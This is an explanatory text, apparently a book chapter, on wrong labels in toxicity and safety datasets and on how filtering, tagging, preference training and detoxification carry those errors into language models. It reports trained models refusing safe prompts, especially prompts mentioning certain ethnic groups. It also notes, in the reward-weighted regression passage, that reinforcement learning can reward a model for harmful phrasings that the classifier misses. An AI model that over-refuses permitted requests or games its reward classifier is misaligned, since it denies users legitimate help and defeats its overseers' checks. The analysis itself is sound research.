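Dataset builders would often rather search for wrong labels than pay people to label everything again. Jigsaw paid 1.5 cents per judgement for Civil Comments, so ten new judgements on each of two million comments, for seven kinds of abuse, would cost about two million dollars. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (*Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, 2023) instead used an algorithm to search eleven sets of safety labels, and changed an average of 6.16% of the labels. Seven of the sets are the Civil Comments labels for toxicity, insults, threats and so on. The other four are labels for conversations with AI assistants. BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, both from Peking University, record whether replies are safe. Anthropic's harmlessness data records which of two conversations is less harmful, and its red-team data records how harmful a conversation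 became when somebody tried to make the assistant misbehave.

### From neighbouring texts to an error rate

The algorithm turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, using a model that gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. It then finds each text's two nearest neighbours and assumes all three have the same true label. If their recorded labels differ, at least one must be wrong.

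The aim is to estimate the noise transition matrix T, whose entries are

Tᵢⱼ = P(recorded label is j | true label is i)

Suppose that 20% of comments are truly toxic, and that annotators call 10% of the non-toxic comments toxic and 30% of the toxic ones non-toxic. The matrix is then

| | Labelled non-toxic | Labelled toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Truly non-toxic | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Truly toxic | 0.3 | 0.7 |

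Nobody can observe these numbers directly, but they determine how often neighbours' labels agree. A single comment is labelled "toxic" with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.22. A comment and its nearest neighbour both have that label with probability 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.7² = 0.106, and a comment and its two nearest neighbours all have it with probability 0.8 × 0.1³ + 0.2 × 0.7³ = 0.069. Anyone with the dataset can count these three frequencies and use them to infer the three unknowns: the two error rates and the share of truly toxic comments. Zhu and colleagues do this by searching for the values that best fit the observed frequencies.

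They summarise the matrix in a credibility score,

Ψ = 1 − ‖T − I‖ / √(2K)

where K is the number of classes, I is the matrix for perfect labels (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere), and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the example, ‖T − I‖ = √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.447 and √(2K) = 2, so the credibility is 0.78. Perfect labels score 1, labels that are always wrong score 0, and coin flips between two classes score 0.5.

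To find individual errors, the algorithm ranks the comments within each label by how few of their neighbours share that label. The matrix determines how many to flag. In the example, 0.08/0.22 = 36% of the comments labelled toxic are truly non-toxic, so the algorithm would flag the top 36% of that ranking. It would also flag 8% of the comments labelled non-toxic. With only two classes, correcting a flagged label means switching it to the other one.

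### What the algorithm changed

Zhu and colleagues trained BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019) on the original and the cleaned labels. The table gives F1 scores for the Civil Comments labels and accuracy for the conversations, all in per cent. The test sets contain only texts whose original and cleaned labels agree.

| Dataset | Labels changed | BERT, original labels | BERT, cleaned labels | GPT-2, original labels | GPT-2, cleaned labels |
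|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 4.82 | 72.5 | 74.3 | 68.1 | 73.7 |
| Severe toxicity | 5.40 | 8.3 | 26.5 | 2.4 | 17.6 |
| Obscenity | 2.22 | 54.4 | 55.5 | 52.6 | 55.8 |
| Sexually explicit | 2.35 | 55.5 | 60.0 | 54.6 | 60.1 |
| Identity attack | 5.74 | 55.4 | 64.8 | 51.6 | 64.6 |
| Insult | 4.39 | 71.9 | 73.7 | 67.3 | 73.1 |
| Threat | 3.95 | 37.6 | 51.0 | 31.3 | 49.0 |
| BeaverTails | 6.96 | 91.6 | 92.1 | 90.3 | 91.3 |
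| SafeRLHF | 4.46 | 90.2 | 91.3 | 91.6 | 92.4 |
| Anthropic harmlessness | 15.11 | 48.0 | 63.2 | 52.2 | 61.5 |
| Anthropic red-team | 12.36 | 82.1 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 84.4 |

The two highest error rates mostly reflect how Zhu and colleagues prepared Anthropic's data. In the harmlessness data, annotators had only compared conversations in pairs. Zhu and colleagues split each pair and labelled one conversation harmless and the other harmful, even if both were harmful. The two often differ only in the last reply, so they are probably near neighbours with opposite labels. The estimated credibility before cleaning was 0.50, the same as for labels assigned by coin flip. In the red-team data, Zhu and colleagues cut long conversations into single exchanges and gave each exchange the label of the whole conversation. An assistant's question about what the user needed help with was labelled harmful because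 of what came later. Without these two datasets, the average error rate falls from 6.16% to 4.5%.

The Civil Comments figures depend on unusually low cut-offs. A comment counted as toxic, or as an identity attack, if 30% of its annotators said so, and 10% was enough for the other five labels. If one annotator in ten considers a comment an insult, it is labeled an insult, and the algorithm may then report a label error where one person held a minority view.

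The estimated matrix for toxicity also fits the data badly. Its error rates, 29.7% and 22.7%, are far above the 4.82% of labels that the algorithm changed. Zhu and colleagues take such gaps as a sign that the cleaning is cautious. But if this matrix were right, at least 22.7% of recorded labels would be "toxic" whatever the true labels were, and only 14% are. The matrix may come from a sample with more toxic comments, but if it doesn't, it must be wrong.

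### What human annotators made of the changes

Zhu and colleagues say that most of these error rates come from the algorithm's detections, which people did not fully verify. For toxicity in Civil Comments, however, in-house annotators reviewed 1,000 labels that the algorithm had flagged and 1,000 random ones that it had not. They found 604 errors, 415 of them among the flagged labels, which Zhu and colleagues report as a hit rate of 68.7%.

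The hit rate for the whole dataset would be much lower, because flagged labels made up half of the sample but less than 5% of the dataset. The annotators also rejected 189 of the 1,000 labels the algorithm had not flagged. At those rates, they would reject about 20% of all the labels, and the algorithm would have flagged only a tenth of those.

More worryingly, the annotators agreed with the original label on 585 of the 1,000 flagged comments. By their judgement, switching every flagged label introduced more errors than it removed. They agreed with 38% of the algorithm's 903 changes to toxic and 75% of its 97 changes to non-toxic. Some of these verdicts are surely differences of opinion, and an annotator giving a personal verdict applies a different standard from a 30% cut-off. But the same doubt applies to the errors that the annotators confirmed.

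The trained models nevertheless improved on this sample, with BERT's F1 score rising from 47.3% to 53.9% and GPT-2's from 41.3% to 55.2%. This is possible because F1 ignores harmless comments that a model correctly leaves alone. On the 1,000 flagged comments, the original labels match the annotators 58.5% of the time and the cleaned labels 41.5%, yet their F1 scores are 10% and 54% respectively. The original labels miss nearly all the toxic comments, while the cleaned labels catch nearly all of them along with 561 harmless ones. A model trained on the cleaned labels probably improves similarly, by flagging more. This is useful for removing as much toxic text as possible, but it would worsen the removal of harmless text described in earlier sections.

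Flagging is more useful if people review the flagged labels. Zhu and colleagues calculate that it would save about 90% of the work of finding toxic comments wrongly labelled non-toxic, assuming these make up 3% of the dataset. Their own check, which covered errors in both directions, suggests a smaller saving. Reviewers rejected 41.5% of flagged labels and 18.9% of the others, so reviewing only flagged labels would roughly halve the work per error found.

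### Errors that neighbours share

The method depends on neighbours having the same true label. When they don't, it counts real differences as label errors. Suppose every label is correct, half the comments are toxic, and one nearest neighbour in five belongs to the other class. Neighbours' labels then differ 20% of the time. If the algorithm uses the same error rate e for both classes, it solves 2e(1 − e) = 0.2 and estimates that 11% of the labels are wrong. Safety conversations seem especially prone to this problem, since a reply that refuses a request and one that fulfils it share a prompt and much of their vocabulary.

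Some of the corrections that Zhu and colleagues chose as examples are questionable for this reason. The algorithm sensibly changed "You cannot legally hack Amazon to get free books" from unsafe to safe. But it also changed instructions for siphoning petrol from unsafe to safe, and a reply naming the best tool for picking a lock from safe to unsafe. A written policy might justify either of the last two changes, but it is hard to think of one that would justify both.

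If annotators mislabel a whole cluster, the algorithm can miss the error because neighbouring examples have the same wrong label. The Davidson dataset's tweets in African American English, nearly all of which are labelled toxic, are a likely case. Many of a harmless tweet's neighbours would probably be in the same dialect and also be wrongly labelled toxic, so the algorithm would not change its label. It would be more likely to flag the few tweets that annotators had labelled non-toxic and "correct" them to toxic.

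Confident learning (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2021), a widely used alternative, relies on a classifier's predicted probabilities instead of neighbours. The classifier must not have seen the texts it scores in training. The method sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability that the classifier gives that class on examples labelled with it. If comments labelled toxic get an average toxicity score of 0.6, a comment labelled non-toxic that scores 0.7 is counted as probably toxic and mislabelled. The method tallies recorded labels against probable true labels in a table called the confident joint, which it uses to estimate error rates and decide how many examples to remove.

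This avoids mistaking a refusal for its neighbour, provided that the classifier can tell them apart. It does little to catch shared errors, because a classifier trained on tweets that nearly everyone mislabelled will confidently predict the same wrong label. Confident learning also assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class, which would make a harmless tweet in African American English as likely to be labelled toxic as any other harmless tweet. Zhu and colleagues make the same assumption in their calculations, though they suggest relaxing it by estimating a separate matrix for each group of similar texts. Neither method can distinguish a minority opinion from a mistake, since both appear as labels that don't fit.

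### Language models as error detectors

Language models can also detect wrong labels directly. In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) found that large pre-trained models did this with high precision, and far more effectively than a classifier built on word vectors. The naturally occurring errors they studied came from film and product reviews, where it is usually clearer than in toxicity data whether a label is wrong.

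*A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) reports much better results on toxicity. A language model labelled conversations on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code, and a validator flagged labels that were likely to be wrong so that people could correct them. Reviewers then checked 5,000 of the 122,883 conversations that the validator had not flagged. They found 11 errors, which implies about 129 in the whole group (0.1%). For comparison, Zhu and colleagues' annotators rejected 19% of the labels that their algorithm had passed.

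The difference arises partly because the GitHub reviewers judged whole conversations, whereas Civil Comments annotators saw single comments. The reviewers were also deciding whether the model's label was correct, and it is easier to accept a plausible label than to arrive at it independently. If the model and the reviewers shared a misreading, the check would not reveal it. Still, sending suspicious labels to people avoids the worst result of Zhu and colleagues' check, in which the algorithm overruled hundreds of labels that people considered correct.

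### Correct preferences between bad replies

Much safety training for language models uses comparisons instead of labels on single texts. An annotator sees two replies to the same prompt and chooses one. Developers then train a reward model to give the chosen reply a higher score, and use the scores to train the language model. Alternatively, they use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the language model to make chosen replies more probable relative to rejected ones.

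A preference label can correctly identify the less harmful of two replies and still train a model to give a bad one. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, the source of the harmlessness data that Zhu and colleagues searched. Crowdworkers, who were given no definition of harm, had tried to get harmful replies out of a model and picked the more harmful of two replies. The other became the chosen reply. The auditors read 4,200 conversations with chosen replies, a tenth of the total. In 11.8%, the model had refused for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful. In 44.5%, it had failed to respond properly, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and had been chosen because the alternative was worse.

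Only one auditor read each conversation. A second reader would have moved some between categories, but the figures are too lopsided for this to matter much. The figures also help explain the high error rate in the harmlessness data. If 43.7% of chosen conversations are harmful, then labelling all chosen conversations harmless makes about 22% of all labels wrong, even if every rejected conversation is correctly labelled harmful. The algorithm changed 15% of the labels. The annotators followed their instructions, so paying for more careful annotators would not have helped.

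To see what models learn from this data, Chehbouni and colleagues trained GPT-2 large and two models of nearly three billion parameters, Pythia and OPT. They chose old models without safety training. They trained each model on the helpful part of the dataset alone, on all of it, or on a version without prompts that mentioned any of 50 identity terms.

| Model | Training data | Refused safe prompts | Refused unsafe prompts |
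|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpful part | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| | All | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| | Without identity terms | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia | Helpful part | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| | All | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| | Without identity terms | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT | Helpful part | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| | All | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| | Without identity terms | 21.4% | 59.3% |

Training on the harmlessness data made the models refuse unsafe requests, but the count of refusals is too high. Chehbouni and colleagues counted replies containing phrases such as "I'm sorry" as refusals, and the trained models often apologised for not understanding the question. GPT-2's replies contained "sorry" 20% of the time after training on all the data, compared with 0.1% after training on only the helpful part. This is unsurprising, since almost half of the chosen replies in the dataset are failures.

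Refusals of safe prompts also depended on which group the prompt mentioned. GPT-2 refused 92% of safe prompts about African Americans and 88% about Hispanic people, but 30% about young people and 20% about older people. Words like "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmless part of the dataset, where crowdworkers were trying to provoke the model, and "old" and "young" are more common in the helpful part. The models seem to have learned to treat mentions of some groups as a sign of a harmful request, as early toxicity classifiers did with "gay". Removing prompts with identity terms reduced refusals for nearly all the groups. It also reduced refusals of unsafe prompts, so some of the improvement may come from having less harmlessness data.

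### Flipping preferences on purpose

Researchers can measure the effect of wrong preferences by swapping the chosen and rejected replies in some pairs. Random swaps do surprisingly little damage to reward models. For *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on about 102,000 safety preferences, starting from Llama models with one and three billion parameters. They randomly swapped the replies in up to 5% of the pairs and tested whether the models still scored safe replies above unsafe ones.

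| Random flips | Safety score, 1 billion parameters | Safety score, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 94.9% |
| 0.5% | 93.2% | 94.7% |
| 1% | 91.9% | 94.5% |
| 2.5% | 92.0% | 93.9% |
| 5% | 92.8% | 93.9% |

Even random flips lowered scores on ordinary chat by about five points at the highest rate. Flipping the pairs that mattered most for safety did far more harm than flipping the same number of pairs at random.

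*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) went up to flip rates of 30% to 40% and found that accuracy held up well while the reward models' confidence moved towards 50%. The training objective explains why. A reward model gives the chosen reply a probability of winning equal to

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the chosen and rejected replies. Suppose that everybody would prefer the first reply, but 30% of similar pairs have been flipped. The best-fitting probability is then 0.7 instead of nearly 1, which requires a score difference of only 0.85. The first reply still gets the higher score, so accuracy doesn't change.

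This works only if fewer than half of the labels are flipped on every kind of pair. Suppose the overall rate is 30%, but all the flips fall on half of the pairs, such as those with long replies. Then 60% of the labels on those pairs are flipped, so the reward model learns to rank them the wrong way round. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tested flips whose probability depends on the pair, and found that accuracy fell sharply as flips became more common. It fell most for DPO and a related method, SimPO.

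Random flips also harm language models trained on preferences, and by more than the reward model results suggest. *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped 10%, 20% and 30% of the preferences in a version of SafeRLHF and tested the trained models on unflipped data. Every training method got worse, and ordinary DPO was highly sensitive to the flips. The paper's own variant of DPO, which limits the influence of pairs that conflict with what the model has already learned, did best at every rate. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found that below a noise rate of 30%, each further 10 percentage points of noise lowered performance by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training was still better than no training at 45% noise, but worse at 50%, where the preferences contain no information.

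That paper also found that three types of noise did similar harm at the same noise rate, which seems to conflict with the results on targeted flips. The targeted flips were a worst case, chosen to do damage. Annotators' shared mistakes probably fall somewhere between that and random noise, but none of these experiments measures where. The experiments also assume that the original preferences are correct. For example, *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) treats SafeRLHF's severity ratings as the truth before flipping some of the resulting labels, so labels at a "0%" noise rate still contain any errors the annotators made.

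### Removing or reversing suspicious pairs

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways to clean preference data on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, a much larger model than BERT or GPT-2. Some methods used GPT-4o or a group of six reward models to find pairs in which the rejected reply looked better, then removed or reversed those pairs. Yeh and Li trained a model on each version of the data with DPO and scored its replies with a separate reward model, where higher scores are better.

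| Treatment of the data | Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 6.32 |
| Pairs GPT-4o doubted, removed | 6.11 | 6.93 |
| Pairs GPT-4o doubted, reversed | 5.77 | 5.75 |
| Pairs most reward models doubted, removed | 7.29 | 8.48 |
| Pairs most reward models doubted, reversed | 7.01 | 3.18 |
| Only pairs with the most complex prompts kept | 6.72 | 7.03 |

Removing pairs worked better than reversing them, especially on SafeRLHF. Reversal helps only if the annotator picked the wrong reply. When both replies are harmful, as in many of the pairs behind Chehbouni and colleagues' figures, reversal replaces one bad example with another. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) found several other sources of unreliable preferences that reversal can't fix, including vague prompts and annotators who used different criteria. GPT-4o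 had to name a winner even when both replies were harmful, so it kept about half of these pairs by chance. The six reward models tended to disagree on them, and Yeh and Li think this made removal more likely.

Keeping only the pairs with complex prompts (the last row of the table) also beat no cleaning on both datasets, although that method never checks whether a preference is correct. Some of the benefit of the other methods may therefore come from dropping poor prompts. Yeh and Li acknowledge that without known correct preferences they can't say how many of the removed pairs were wrong. The most successful cleaning method and the scoring also both relied on reward models. The scoring model was not one of the six used for cleaning, but it may well score the same responses highly.

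In other experiments, reversing preference pairs helped. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the 25% of pairs in Anthropic's dataset that a model judged wrong, and DPO on the result beat DPO on the original pairs. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that the 20% of pairs with the weakest preferences hurt a reward model's accuracy, and that reversing them improved it. Yeh and Li tried a similar method on Anthropic's dataset and scored 5.25, lower than the 6.00 without cleaning. The 2024 paper measured how well a reward model predicted preferences on a validation set, while Yeh and Li measured the replies of a language model trained on the reversed pairs.

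## Training language models on toxicity scores

Toxicity scores can affect a language model during pretraining, when it learns language by predicting the next word in billions of words of text. Preference data is used much later, when the model can already write. If the classifier wrongly gives high toxicity scores to pretraining text in a dialect or about a group of people, the model may learn less about that dialect or group.

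Developers can use toxicity scores in three ways. They can filter the pretraining text by deleting documents that score above a threshold. They can keep all the text but tag each passage as good or bad, and later ask the model for good text. Or they can pretrain on ordinary text and then steer the output, for example by discarding high-scoring drafts or rewarding low-scoring ones.

Suppose a classifier wrongly gives a high toxicity score to an article about a gay couple's wedding. If the developer filters out high-scoring text, the model is not trained on the article. If the developer tags the article instead, the model learns its content but also learns to avoid generating similar text when prompted for good text. Steering does not remove what the model learned from the article, but it makes the model less likely to generate anything similar.

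### Filtering with a word list

The crudest filters check pages against a list of words instead of using a classifier. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) audited C4, a collection of 365 million English web pages used to train many language models. C4's creators deleted every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words. The list was originally compiled to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions, and it includes "sex" as well as slurs.

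This removed about 8% of the pages and 21% of the text. The deleted pages were on average more than three times as long as the others, presumably because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word. Dodge and colleagues clustered 100,000 deleted pages by topic and found that only 31% fell into clusters that were mostly sexual. Other clusters were about medicine, law or politics.

The filter was more likely to delete pages containing words for sexual orientations than pages containing any other identity terms they checked. They read a sample of 50 pages and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be non-offensive or non-sexual. Most of the sample was therefore text the filter was meant to catch, but a large minority was not.

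The differences by dialect were larger. Using the same dialect model as Sap and colleagues, the audit found that the list removed 42% of pages in African American English (AAE) and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in white-aligned English. The dialect model may mistake swearing for AAE, so the 42% figure is uncertain. But the list contains the casual form of the n-word, so it would remove many harmless AAE pages.

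After filtering, 0.07% of the pages in C4 were in AAE. By the audit's figures, the share would have been about 0.11% without the word list. AAE was therefore scarce mainly because few of the web pages the creators started with were in AAE, and the filter then removed two-fifths of those that were.

Some developers knowingly discard harmless text in order to remove more harmful text. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a list of blocked websites whose thresholds the builders set by hand to catch as much harmful text as possible, and reports that the list includes "a lot of non-harmful websites". This is reasonable if missing a harmful site does more damage than losing a harmless one. But the builders would need to know which harmless sites they lost, since losing a thousand shopping sites matters less than losing the few sites that discuss a rare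 subject.

### Filtering with a classifier

Unlike a word list, a classifier can take the rest of the page into account. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models on a version of C4 without the word-list filter, after removing documents that scored above various Perspective thresholds. They used Perspective to measure how often each model produced toxic text. They also trained each model further on three labelled datasets to see how well it could recognise toxicity, and tested it on answering questions. The table gives changes relative to the model trained on the full dataset.

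| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 0.06 | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Score above 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Score above 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Score above 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Any word from the list | 78.6% | −25.6% | −1.8% | – |

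Models trained on data with less toxic text generated less of it, but they were also worse at recognising it. With the strictest filter, most of the loss in recognition came from DynaHate, a dataset of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers. The score on its last round fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while the score on another dataset, ToxiGen, only fell from 91.1 to 90.2. This matters to developers who want to use the model as a moderator, since people also disguise abuse to get it past moderators.

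Filtering also leaves less text to learn from, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the loss in question answering. But it can't be the whole explanation, because removing the 8% of documents with the lowest toxicity scores made the models better at answering questions. Books are part of the reason that toxic and useful text overlap. In the Pile, another collection they studied, books had the highest toxicity scores of any source, but a separate classifier also rated them as high in quality. Leaving out books reduced toxic output by 6.2% and question-answering performance by 2.7%.

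The table doesn't show how many of the deleted documents were harmless. Longpre and colleagues stress that they have no ground truth, and that "toxic" in their paper only means that a document triggered the classifier. Removing documents that scored above 0.7 reduced toxic output about as much as the word list did and deleted a third less text. This suggests that the classifier is the better filter, but the comparison favored it because the same classifier, Perspective, was also used to score the output.

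### What filtered models lose

The best evidence on who is harmed by these errors comes from Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They pretrained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4 and compared it with models trained only on documents with Perspective scores up to 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. These thresholds kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. C4 had already been filtered with the word list, and only 0.6% of its documents scored 0.5 or more, so the strictest threshold removed more than a hundred documents for each one that Perspective rated as probably toxic.

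To measure what the models had lost, Welbl and colleagues used the loss on new text, which for a text of n words or word fragments (tokens) is

−(1/n) Σₜ ln p(xₜ | the text before it)

where xₜ is the token at position t. The loss is low if the model gives high probabilities to the words that actually come next. With the strictest filter, the loss was about the same as for an unfiltered model of less than a third the size. It rose by 7% on documents that Perspective considered least toxic and by 34% on those it considered most toxic.

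The increases were also uneven across groups. Without filtering, the losses on Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors were almost identical, at 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for sentences about female actors. Before filtering, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of the four ethnic groups tested, but it had the largest increase. Tweets in AAE started with a higher loss than tweets in white-aligned English (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

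Some of the overall deterioration would have happened with any filter that removed 78% of the documents. Training a model on a random 22% of C4 would show how much, but the researchers compared the filtered model only with one trained on the full collection and with the smaller model. The differences between groups are harder to explain by the loss of data. When the researchers tested Perspective, it scored 27.9% of AAE tweets and 15.4% of white-aligned tweets above 0.5, so a filter based on it will usually remove a larger share of AAE text.

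A wrong label does the most harm when the text is rare. A model will still learn about cooking if a filter wrongly deletes a thousand recipes, because millions remain. But if the filter deletes a thousand pages in a dialect that makes up 0.1% of the collection, the remaining pages may not be enough for the model to learn the dialect. Correcting the classifier later restores the deleted pages only if the developer pretrains the model again.

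### Tagging text instead of deleting it

Tagging avoids this loss because the model still trains on all the text. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) call their version conditional training in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They split documents from the Pile into sentences and scored each one with Detoxify, the open classifier trained on Jigsaw's data. They put a "good" marker before each sentence below a toxicity threshold and a "bad" marker before the others. They trained a 124-million-parameter model to predict the text and markers together. To generate non-toxic text, they put the "good" marker in front and let the model continue.

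The model's output had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a conventionally pretrained model. Conditional training also did better than filtering and three other methods at reducing toxicity while keeping the output close to GPT-3's. Korbak and colleagues used this closeness as a rough measure of general ability.

Wrong labels still affect what the model writes. Suppose 1% of sentences mention gay people, and the classifier marks 40% of these as bad but only 5% of all others. The share of "good" sentences that mention gay people is then

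(0.01 × 0.60) / (0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.95) = 0.63%

A model that has learned the markers well will therefore mention gay people about 37% less often than the original text does. Deleting the sentences marked toxic would have the same effect on the output, but a model trained with markers is also trained on those sentences, so it can still understand a user who writes one. Tagging by sentence also limits the damage from a single error, whereas a whole-document filter may discard a novel because of a few scenes.

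Unlikelihood training, one of the rival methods, lowers the probability of every word in a passage labeled toxic, so a wrong label trains the model against harmless text. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), which returns to these experiments, reports that unlikelihood training held up better than conditional training against prompts designed to provoke toxic output. A developer might therefore have a good reason to choose it, even though it is the method in which wrong labels do the most damage.

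Korbak and colleagues also found that using the markers from the beginning reduced toxicity much more than introducing them only later in training. If correct labels have more influence when they come early, wrong ones probably do too. Marking only a fraction of the text may be enough, though, since *Aligning language models with human preferences* cites good results from later work that did this.

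### Steering and rewarding the output

The remaining methods start from a model that has already been pretrained. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested four of them on GPT-2:

- DAPT trains the model further on comments labelled non-toxic.
- PPLM trains a small classifier on the model's internal activity. Each time the model chooses a word, PPLM adjusts that activity towards a lower predicted toxicity.
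- GeDi combines the model's probabilities for the next word with those of a smaller model trained on non-toxic text.
- Output filtering generates ten drafts and keeps the one with the lowest toxicity score.

All four methods used training data from Civil Comments, excluding comments that between 10% and 50% of annotators had called toxic. Xu and colleagues measured perplexity on non-toxic tweets. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a model that typically gives the right next word a probability of 1 in 50 has a perplexity of 50. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities.

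Each AAE tweet in the test had a white-aligned equivalent with the same meaning, so differences in subject can't explain the results for dialect. The original GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on white-aligned English. As Xu and colleagues increased the strength of GeDi, the ratio rose to almost 400. No sensible developer would release a model so nearly useless for AAE, but the gap also grew with the strength of the other methods.

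Because perplexity measures only how well a model predicts text, Xu and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare continuations from GPT-2 with and without detoxification. The prompts were the first halves of 50 AAE tweets and 50 white-aligned tweets. All four methods reduced toxicity, but the quality was consistently worse after AAE prompts, especially in staying on topic. Workers preferred GeDi's continuation for topicality only half as often after AAE prompts as after white-aligned ones. Part of the general drop in quality probably arose because the methods were trained on news comments but tested on tweets. With 50 prompts per dialect, the effect sizes are imprecise, but their direction matches the perplexity results.

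Leaving out the disputed comments prevented none of these problems. Xu and colleagues attribute them to annotators' shared misreadings of AAE and to the imbalance around words like "gay" described earlier. Both can remain in the data even when annotators agree.

Output filtering can also do harm that the loss barely registers. Suppose a filter accepts every possible text with a probability of at least ε. The chance that the filtered model produces a given text is then at least ε times what it was before. Taking logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens gives the result that Welbl and colleagues proved:

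increase in loss per token ≤ −(ln ε) / n

If a filter rejects 99% of all texts about women, ε is 0.01, and the loss on a text of 100 tokens rises by at most 0.046. The model would almost never write about women, even though this rise is tiny compared with the losses of about 3.4 reported above. So a small rise in loss for some group doesn't rule out harm, though a large rise is good evidence of it.

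Developers can also make the score part of training, by rewarding the model for low-scoring text. Korbak and colleagues tested a simple form, reward-weighted regression, in which each sentence of the training text counts in proportion to

exp(−s/β)

where s is its toxicity score and β sets how strongly the score matters. With a filter or a tag, an error only matters if it moves the score across the threshold. Here every error counts. If a harmless sentence gets 0.6 when it should get 0.1, and β is 0.5, it has 37% of the influence it should have. If β is 0.1, it has less than 1%. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own text and the classifier scores that, so the model can also discover harmful phrasings that the classifier misses, and training will reward it for them.

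### Where scores and human judgements parted

Welbl and colleagues combined filtered pretraining with two ways of changing the output, PPLM and a draft filter. The filter generated up to four continuations and looked for one with a very low toxicity score. They tested the models on RealToxicityPrompts, the collection of sentence openings described earlier. The middle columns show the probability that at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 on Perspective. The last column shows the rank correlation between Perspective's scores and human ratings of longer continuations.

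| Model | After toxic openings | After non-toxic openings | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Pretraining text filtered at 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Also with draft filter | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Also with PPLM | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

At least three people rated each of 300 continuations per model. Their average ratings and the Perspective scores both showed that the detoxified models were less toxic, so the improvement was real. But after strong detoxification, the raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic.

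When detoxification works, we should expect a larger share of the classifier's remaining flags to be wrong. Suppose that out of 1,000 continuations, a classifier correctly flags 100 toxic ones and wrongly flags 10 harmless ones, so 9% of its flags are wrong. If detoxification removes 95 of the toxic continuations and five of the wrongly flagged ones, half of the remaining flags are wrong, although the classifier hasn't changed. A developer who keeps reducing the score after that point is increasingly training the model on the classifier's mistakes.

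Many of those mistakes involved familiar words. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the unfiltered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, and in 30.2% of those from the model with the strictest pretraining filter. The filtered model produced far fewer flagged texts overall, so the higher percentage doesn't mean that it wrote about gay people more often. One of the researchers read 50 of these continuations and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% toxic and the rest unclear. This is only one person's reading, but it suggests the true error rate for this word is somewhere between a third and two-thirds.

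The correlations in the table don't fall steadily. Adding PPLM brought the correlation back up to 0.49, and PPLM alone had a higher correlation (0.59) than the unfiltered model. The strongest combination left only three continuations in the highest range of scores, too few to judge how common its false alarms were. The evidence that high scores became unreliable therefore comes mainly from the other models.

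Perspective scores and human ratings also disagreed when tweets were used as prompts. After strict filtering, the probability of at least one toxic continuation was 0.22 for AAE prompts and 0.14 for white-aligned ones, according to Perspective. Human raters gave average toxicities of 0.02 and 0.04, a difference well within the margin of error for 100 samples each. The raters had received no information about dialect, so they had not been primed to rate AAE leniently.

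### Grading a model with its own filter

Without the human raters, Welbl and colleagues would have had little reason to doubt the scores. A hypothetical example illustrates Hartmann and colleagues' objection to using one tool as both filter and grader. A classifier recognises open insults, misses veiled ones, and flags harmless mentions of gay people. A developer trains a model to get low scores from this classifier and counts the following among 1,000 replies before and after training.

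| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Open insults (flagged) | 60 | 3 |
| Veiled insults (not flagged) | 40 | 40 |
| Harmless mentions of gay people (flagged) | 20 | 1 |
| Toxicity according to the classifier | 8.0% | 0.4% |
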